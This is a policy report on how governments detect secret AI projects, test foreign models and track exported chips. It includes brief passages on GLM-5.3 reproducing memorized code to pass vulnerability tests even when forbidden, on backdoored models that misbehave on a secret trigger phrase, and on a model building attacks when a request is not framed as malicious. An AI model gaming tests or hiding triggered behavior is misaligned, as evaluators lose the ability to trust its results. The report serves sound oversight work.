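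A secret project is much harder to hide when more people know about it. If each person who knew had a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year, and all decided independently, a project known to 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of exposure within the year. With 300 people, the chance would be 26%. The real odds are unknown, and a state would presumably choose its staff for loyalty.

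Employees, contractors and local residents could all inform on a hidden project, and governments could offer them money, anonymity and legal help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. But US law protects those informants and binds their employers. A foreign government can offer a reward, but it can't protect someone still living under the state they informed on. Wasil and colleagues also expect that a determined state might stop employees from contacting a monitor. They suggest regular in-person interviews, which the state would have to permit.

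A government can also monitor where AI researchers work. Two of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison include this. If several leading specialists left known laboratories for undisclosed jobs, a rival government might suspect a new project and look harder for its data center. Such departures are weak evidence by themselves, since AI companies also keep much of their research private and people change jobs for many reasons.

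Signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, is little help in finding a data center by its network traffic, because the heavy, distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips inside the site. The traffic that crosses the public internet is modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the building, so a government can use them to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a whole country.

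Intelligence agencies can also intercept an official's message or steal a budget document. Either can reveal a project whatever its size, so these sources are less likely to fail for the same reasons as satellites. Their main drawback is that other countries can't easily check them. A government that learned of a secret site from an informant might have to choose between proving its accusation and protecting the informant.

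### US legislation on assessing foreign AI

The details of American intelligence work on foreign AI are classified, but the published parts of recent legislation give some idea of what lawmakers want. U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write a strategy for coordinating the collection and analysis of foreign intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies", and for sharing it with departments responsible for matters such as export controls and regulation. That section doesn't single out AI. The law orders a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgment by the intelligence agencies, on China's progress in biotechnology, but not on its progress in AI. The law's intelligence provisions on AI mainly concern protecting American systems from theft and governing the agencies' own use of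 the technology.

The military part of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), is more direct. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026. Among other things, the committee must assess how adversaries' use of AI could develop, including any attempt to build artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

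The committee may not produce much. As of June 30, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (*The NDAA*, 2026) had found no public sign that the Pentagon had set it up, though the law doesn't require an announcement. They note that it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before the report is due.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a proposed requirement for the Director of National Intelligence to analyze the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a license. The committee also wants such an analysis before the United States enters an AI agreement with a foreign government. Both analyses would cover the other country's export controls, dealings with China and likely uses of the technology. The license analysis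 would also explain how the intelligence agencies would check compliance with the license's conditions. A separate three-year pilot program would have the National Security Agency share threat intelligence with AI developers.

The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence passed a bill that would increase funding for intelligence agencies to use advanced AI models. It would also require the agencies to report their spending and staffing for intelligence from public sources. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House had included major reforms to public-source intelligence the year before, but the final law omitted them. Moylan, the delegate from Guam, has offered an amendment that would require the Commerce Department to report annually on China's advanced AI capabilities, including its chips.

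None of these provisions requires a search for undeclared data centers abroad, although the classified parts of the legislation might. Two less prominent passages could affect such a search. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence complains of low funding for commercial satellite images and of gaps in the basic imagery that agencies collect. The House bill would stop satellite companies that work for the government from publishing images that could harm national security, which might leave independent researchers with fewer images to study.

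### The dispute over concealing a frontier project

People who doubt that a state could hide a frontier project emphasize its size. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could do in about a day what the hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need 116 days to do. To compete with the largest American developers, a secret project would need far more chips, along with the buildings, power and staff to use them, and any of these could reveal it.

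Some commentators argue that a centralized state could direct chips, electricity and people to a single project without public discussion, in a country where heavy industry already uses enormous amounts of power. They also cite DeepSeek, which trained highly capable models despite limited access to advanced chips. If a few hundred excellent researchers and several thousand chips are enough, the project would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, which shows how much more compute a developer may want once it has customers, but a secret project would not have customers.

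The history of nuclear weapons gives some support to both sides. Iraq ran a covert program that inspectors uncovered only in 1991. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence states that China has conducted annual nuclear-weapons-related tests at its Lop Nur site since signing the test ban treaty in 1996, and that it took steps to avoid detection by the treaty's monitoring network. The committee mentions one Chinese test that the network detected, in June 2020. The site itself was not secret, however. Wasil and colleagues cite a private group, the Open Nuclear Network, that used commercial satellite images to show new tunneling and drilling there. American intelligence also learned enough about the tests for the committee to describe them publicly. If AI follows the same pattern, a rival will usually know that a large facility exists but will often be unsure what happens inside it.

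Much of the disagreement depends on what the secret project is for. Matching the world's best models in secret gets harder as other developers build larger data centers. But a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, gets easier for a state to develop, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach any given level. Koopmanschap and Barten add that new training methods may work across scattered sites with slow connections, so a project would not need one large building.

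They don't estimate how fast the requirement is falling. At a moderate rate, such as halving every year, an ability that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 6,000 in four years. A project that would be difficult to conceal now would then be too small for satellites to find reliably, even if nobody tried to hide it. More efficient chips would reduce its power demand further.

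## What can a government learn by testing foreign models?

A government has to test foreign models to learn what they can do, because satellite images and chip counts don't show this. Testing works even if nobody knows where the developer trained the model, but it requires access to the model.

### Open weights and closed models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), foreign governments can test it without anyone's permission. The American center CAISI, now named CAISSI, downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Because the center never used Z.ai's online service, the company couldn't see the questions, substitute a different model or cut the testers off.

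Testers of a closed model have to accept the developer's terms. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was in effect closed at first because Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026, without the weights, which it promised to release by July 27. On July 23, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

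Outsiders can't test a model until its developer chooses to release it. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to work on safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Leading American companies mostly offer their strongest models only through their own services, while Chinese developers have favored open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The United States can therefore examine China's best released models more freely than China can examine America's. But China can learn more about American data centers than the United States can about Chinese ones, because American public records contain more information.

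Beijing could end this advantage by restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party write in a November 20, 2026 report that Beijing has reportedly considered doing so.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on May 1, 2026. It used nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scored answers, in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine aren't public. CAISI built one of them, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other is the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation shares that part with only a few outside parties.

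The table compares DeepSeek's model with two American ones, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Public | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Yes | 79% | 72% | 74% |
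| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | No | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99% | 94% | 96% |

DeepSeek's score on the hacking challenges is an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of them.

To turn the nine scores into one, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model gets an ability, θ, and every task a difficulty, δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

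p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

An AI model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and that chance rises toward 100% the further ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded successes and failures of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, which put older and newer systems on one scale. It gave the five domains equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together counted as much as the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles alone.

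CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would therefore succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

Finally, CAISI estimated the gap in months. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out roughly eight months earlier, so CAISI concluded that the DeepSeek model was about eight months behind. This figure measures the time between the two models' releases and doesn't predict how long DeepSeek will need to match GPT-5.5.

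DeepSeek's own results imply a gap of only two months, because its model was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the benchmarks it chose to report. CAISI's table helps explain the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 or came within five points of it on six of the nine benchmarks, but trailed it by 14 to 17 points on the other three: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The mathematics tests had little room to show a gap, since all three models scored above 90% on each.

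CAISI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on three benchmarks. It had committed to the whole set in advance, so it did not choose those three for DeepSeek's poor results on them. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to make sure it was running the model properly.

### Private tests and public tests

Nobody outside CAISI can reproduce the PortBench result. DeepSeek can't inspect the tasks for mistakes, and a third country has to take the score on trust. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reported that when CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the center, announced that "American AI dominates".

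Private tests are useful because developers can train models on public ones, deliberately or not. Irregular, an AI security company, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed without understanding the flaw. In some of those runs, the memorized code only supported a finding the model had already made, so 80% overstates how often memory supplied the answer. But GLM-5.3 kept reproducing memorized code in separate tests that explicitly forbade it, and cutting off internet access doesn't remove memorized code. Irregular had seen the same behavior in closed models.

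Memorization is unlikely to explain the whole difference between DeepSeek's figures and CAISI's. The hacking challenges are public too, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still did much worse on them than Opus 4.6.

Several governments can partly get around the problem by running their own private tests and comparing conclusions. Britain has done this the longest. Japan's AI Safety Institute joined on October 30, 2026, with an evaluation that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Allies may share a bias, but they are less likely to make the same technical mistake.

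### Why estimates of the gap differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* had estimated a gap of four to eight months, using data collected by others.

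UK AISI measured only cyber abilities, and it warns against drawing conclusions about anything else. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, ranging in difficulty from what a data analyst might manage to what needs an expert. The second was a group of simulated computer networks, in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on the best-known network, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

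The two kinds of test gave different gaps for the same model:

| Tester | Chinese model | Test | American model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
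| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | All benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

The table leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's result on the simulated network "The Last Ones", where it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and not among the best at its release. The gap on that test was therefore more than seven months, outside UK AISI's headline range. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has few of them. Their results also don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

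The two governments tested GLM-5.2's cyber abilities on different tasks and both found it level with Opus 4.6, which makes the finding more credible. That puts the model four months behind the United States in cyber abilities, but CAISI estimates that it is six months behind overall, so the four-month figure would understate China's lag in AI generally.

A government's choice of which models to test matters as much as its choice of tests. UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is equivalent to comparing Chinese models with US ones only while the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best Chinese models are open-weight.

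The way a tester runs a model also affects its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the date of the test. It grows after a Chinese model comes out, until the next one appears. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July but ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Kimi K3 fell because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

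### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In the joint test, Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the leading American models. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is an attack that can run any code the attacker chooses. The best American models achieved this for about 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. UK AISI and CAISI did not express this gap in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was less certain than other models' scores because it relied on ExploitBench alone.

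GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai's own figures show how much a developer can gain by choosing the test. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model. It did much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%.

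CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September, called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April and made available only to selected organizations. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Fasano and colleagues published the comparison for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the result fits CAISI's estimate, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

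Irregular's tests suggest a larger gap with the newest models. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The scenarios weren't identical, so the results can't be used to estimate the gap in months.

### What a test misses

A test measures the abilities and weaknesses that the tester thought to look for. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models examined their security and censorship as well as their abilities, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused to build an attack when the task wasn't presented as malicious.

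Hidden behavior is much harder to find. A developer could train a model to act normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code or leak data. NIST lists searching for such backdoors among CAISI's duties. If a tester sends a model 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees nothing wrong, the tester can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than about three in 10,000 prompts of that kind. But the test reveals almost nothing about how the model would respond to a secret phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. Open weights help a little, because researchers can examine the model's internal workings as well as its answers, but failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that there isn't one.

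CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, and it cautions that Z.ai's and DeepSeek's online services might behave differently, especially in tests of security and safeguards. A government whose citizens use those services would have to test them separately, and the operators could change them the next day. Users can also alter the downloaded models. CAISI left the Chinese models' built-in refusals in place, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

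CAISI's eight-month figure measures the gap between the two countries' best publicly released models. Developers in both countries may have stronger models that they haven't released, or that they make only for their governments, and public tests can't measure the gap between those models.

A test also doesn't show how a developer made the model. An analyst can read a model's size from its weights, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data, which the weights don't show. They also don't show which chips the developer used, or where. A high score may come from a large training run, better algorithms or distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. A government trying to enforce a compute threshold therefore has reason to investigate a surprisingly capable model, but can't treat its capability as proof of a violation.

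### Chinese models in American products

Testing a model doesn't show who is using it. The House chairmen spent seven months investigating who uses Chinese models in their own country, where they can at least demand answers. They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. They concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely because the models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the leading American ones. They also concluded that much of this use is hard to track.

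The openness that makes these models easy to test also makes them hard to trace. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it as part of a product without anyone disclosing its origin. Each adaptation may also behave differently from the version that CAISI tested. The chairmen compare the problem to the Huawei equipment in American telephone networks, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace. They think AI models will be harder to trace because there is no physical device to find. They also warn that the behavior of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

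That warning is reasonable as a statement about testing, because a clean result proves little about backdoors. It applies to any model whose training the user can't inspect, including closed American ones, although the chairmen's concern is that Chinese developers answer to Beijing.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advises Britain not to follow if Washington tightens its restrictions on Chinese AI. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt British firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. The article recommends that Britain instead build on UK AISI's technical credibility. This makes more sense for cyber abilities, which UK AISI can measure, than for hidden behavior, which nobody can yet rule out.

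### How large a lead is enough?

Governments use estimates of the gap for different purposes. UK AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to use the best closed models to fix their systems before anyone can download a comparable model without safeguards. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the open-weight model is Chinese.

People in Washington mostly treat the gap between American and Chinese models as a measure of the American lead. The House chairmen write that it is no longer safe to assume that Chinese models are six months behind in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. CAISI puts GLM-5.3 four months behind, which supports their claim but doesn't show that the lead is gone. The chairmen's main example is that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview was no longer the best American model when GLM-5.3 came out.

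Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, argues that such numbers matter less in American policy than the fear of losing. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked people there how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

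Qian says people fill the gap in the argument by citing China's other supposed advantages, such as electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use that power for computing. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development, because no measured lead will ever seem large enough.

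Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the opposing case in an essay that Qian quotes. He argues that if democracies slow their AI development by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible, to leave room for a slowdown.

The range of estimates gives some support to Amodei's argument. Suppose American developers stopped improving their models for six months while Chinese developers kept up their pace. If the Chinese developers started eight months behind, as CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would still be two months behind after the pause. If they started four months behind, as CAISI found for GLM-5.3 on cyber, they would be two months ahead. A cautious government would want a margin for that uncertainty, and a further margin for models it has never seen.

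But this calculation may be too pessimistic. If Chinese progress depends partly on distilling American models, as the House chairmen allege, a pause in the United States would slow China as well. Uncertainty about the lead does justify a margin, but its advocates could state how large it should be. Unless they do, no test result can show that the United States is far enough ahead to slow down.

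## What does supplying chips, cloud and software let a government see?

The companies that sold or rented out the chips used to train a model may know which chips they were, something the model's weights don't show. Their own governments can demand their records. The United States has the most to gain from this, because Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American. It also applies its export rules to many chips made abroad, on the grounds that they depend on American technology. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis of the latest US rule, the United States still claims this authority for every destination in the world.

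### From chipmaking machine to data center

Nvidia designs AI chips and pays other companies to make them. TSMC makes the processor and then packages it, which means joining it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory that feed it data quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and that no other company can match the scale of TSMC's packaging. A monitor could therefore count new chips using records from a handful of companies. Once the chips are sold, many more companies hold the relevant records.

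| Step | What the records can show | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Which factory bought each machine, and its repairs | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication and packaging | Who designed a chip, and how many TSMC made | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | How many stacks each customer bought | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Sale | Serial numbers and the first buyer | Chip designers, server makers, dealers |
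| Export license | The stated recipient and use | The licensing government |
| Shipping | Sender, destination and declared contents | Carriers and customs offices |
| Installation and repair | Which machines a technician saw, and where | Server makers and contractors |
| Drivers and monitoring software | Which machines are running, and roughly where | The customer, sometimes the chip designer |

A monitor can check some of these records against each other. An Nvidia H200 contains six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 6 million stacks are enough for about 1 million H200s. If TSMC reported packaging only 900,000, the monitor would have to account for the other 600,000 stacks as inventory, spares or rejects, or suspect that TSMC's count omitted up to 100,000 chips.

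Most of the early records are outside the United States. In November 2026 the US and nine partners agreed to work together to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology (VOA, 2026). South Korea signed, but the Netherlands and Taiwan, where ASML and TSMC are based, weren't among the ten.

US export rules give Washington some information from foreign factories. A factory or packaging company that handles an advanced chip for a designer that lacks US approval must presume that the chip is a controlled data-center chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption. A Chinese designer that wants a foreign factory to make its chip may now have to reveal the project in a license application.

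A bill called the Match Act could also give Washington information about chipmaking machines in China. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines there. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the current version allows servicing with US permission. A ban would hurt Chinese factories more, but Washington could learn from each request for permission which machine had broken down and who was using it.

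The last two rows of the table are the least reliable. A technician sees only the machines the customer wants repaired, and smuggled chips may never come back for warranty repairs. A customer can also ask an intermediary to download the drivers.

### Export controls as a source of information

Export controls are mainly meant to keep chips away from certain buyers, but they also give the government information. To get a license, a seller has to say who will receive the chips and what they will be used for. The government can compare these statements with intelligence about the buyer, and officials can visit later to check whether the chips are there.

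In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses chip exports, began considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the conditions. The seller must identify and document the users further down the chain, disclose anyone expected to use the chips remotely, and restrict resale. The chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States on their way from Taiwan, mainly so the government can collect a 25% tariff, but this also gives American officials a chance to count them.

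Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. The US government would have had at least the name of a recipient for each chip. But Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licenses. As a result, the policy now gives the government little new information about China.

American officials also find it hard to check what an applicant says about a buyer in China, because they have little power to demand answers there. Tang and Tran note that the buyer can move the chips after they arrive or hide the real user behind a shell company. Chinese policy also encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology, so even an honest description of a commercial customer may not show who benefits.

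In other countries the main limit is capacity. Members of a working group that Tang and Tran convened said the chip market is too large for regulators to monitor comprehensively. Suppliers do some of the checking themselves, which extends the government's reach but leaves those checks to the company that made the sale. Nvidia, for example, says it visits customers' sites after shipment to make sure its products are still where they are allowed to be.

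### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If each chip were equal to an H100, the median would be about 5% of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million estimate for China's whole stock, and the low end would be less than half a percent. The smuggling estimate also covers only 2024, and US rules have changed several times since.

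ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports Nvidia's view that smuggling is negligible compared with China's own chip production. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry, for its part, has called recent espionage allegations involving Nvidia unfounded.

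Sales records can identify a server's first buyer without showing where the server went next. Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200, in a Shanghai data center. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* reports that the server maker Gigabyte then confirmed it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, which it did not name. Gigabyte could trace the servers to that customer once they had been found, but its records had not shown that they had left Malaysia.

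The estimates also don't count chips that stay where the seller sent them but that Chinese users access over the internet. For several years, using American chips this way was simpler than smuggling them.

### How location verification works

Location verification is a technical check on where an exported chip is. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and sends back. The server measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

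greatest possible distance = (round-trip time × signal speed) ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Suppose a license says that a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 500 km away:

(5 × 200) ÷ 2 = 500 km

A cheater with a faster link could send signals no faster than light, which travels about 300 km per millisecond. That would raise the limit to 750 km. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a reply from Hainan would take at least 20 milliseconds through fiber, or 13 at the speed of light. The 5-millisecond reply therefore proves that the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, provided that nobody has copied its key.

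A slow reply is much less informative. If the reply takes 25 milliseconds, the chip could be in China or near the server on a congested network. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the test can confirm that an honest customer's chip is nearby but can't prove that a missing chip is in China. Using servers in several places narrows down the location, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

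According to Tang and Tran's working group, early prototypes locate a chip to within a few hundred miles. An error of 300 miles (about 480 km), which corresponds to almost 5 milliseconds of unexplained delay, is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but too large to distinguish Hanoi from the Chinese city of Nanning, about 330 km away. The working group expects accuracy to improve if chipmakers invest even modestly in it.

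A smuggler can also keep a chip offline so that it never responds to location checks. A missing response is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chip is, and the chip may be broken or switched off. Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. For example, a processor in Johor can respond promptly to every check while training a model for a company in Beijing.

The working group therefore sees location checks mainly as a way to decide where to send inspectors. If an exporter has sold 100,000 chips and 98% of them reply promptly, officials can concentrate on the other 2,000, though most of those probably failed to reply promptly for innocent reasons. According to ynet, *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by Georgetown University's CSET, found timing checks to be the most cost-effective of the available methods, but noted that they reveal smuggling only after it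 has happened.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

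The bill is not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included it, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more control over chip exports. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to put all three in the final text. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the three measures now have a good chance of becoming law.

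How much the government learns will depend on the mechanism it chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the draft as allowing inspections, written statements by companies, or signals from the chips. A written statement adds little to a license application because both depend on the company's word, while a timed signal gives the government physical evidence.

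The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't confirm his account. ynet reports that Foster now plans a stricter bill that would require a valid license before a chip could run. That would go well beyond monitoring, and it would give China another reason to distrust American chips.

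Nvidia already has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, and announced on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips must use it. Nvidia says the tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It covers more than 100,000 processors, equal to about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count.

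According to CafeF, which cites The Register, the software records power use, temperature, hardware settings and network delay. A certificate built into each processor signs the data, and the software sends it to Nvidia for checking. The certificate makes it hard to pass off one chip as another. The delay measurement may be easier to falsify if it comes from software on a computer the customer controls. An outside server that timed the chip's replies would provide better evidence.

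The requirement also leaves out companies that buy chips for their own use, and a smuggler could pose as one of them. But if a cloud company complies, Nvidia could learn more than the location of the chips, because a chip's power use and temperature show whether it is busy.

### What a cloud provider knows

A company that rents out chips has to measure what each customer uses in order to charge for it. Its bills show how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, which is enough to put a limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, or about 5.2 × 10⁶ seconds. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the chips would perform:

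2,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

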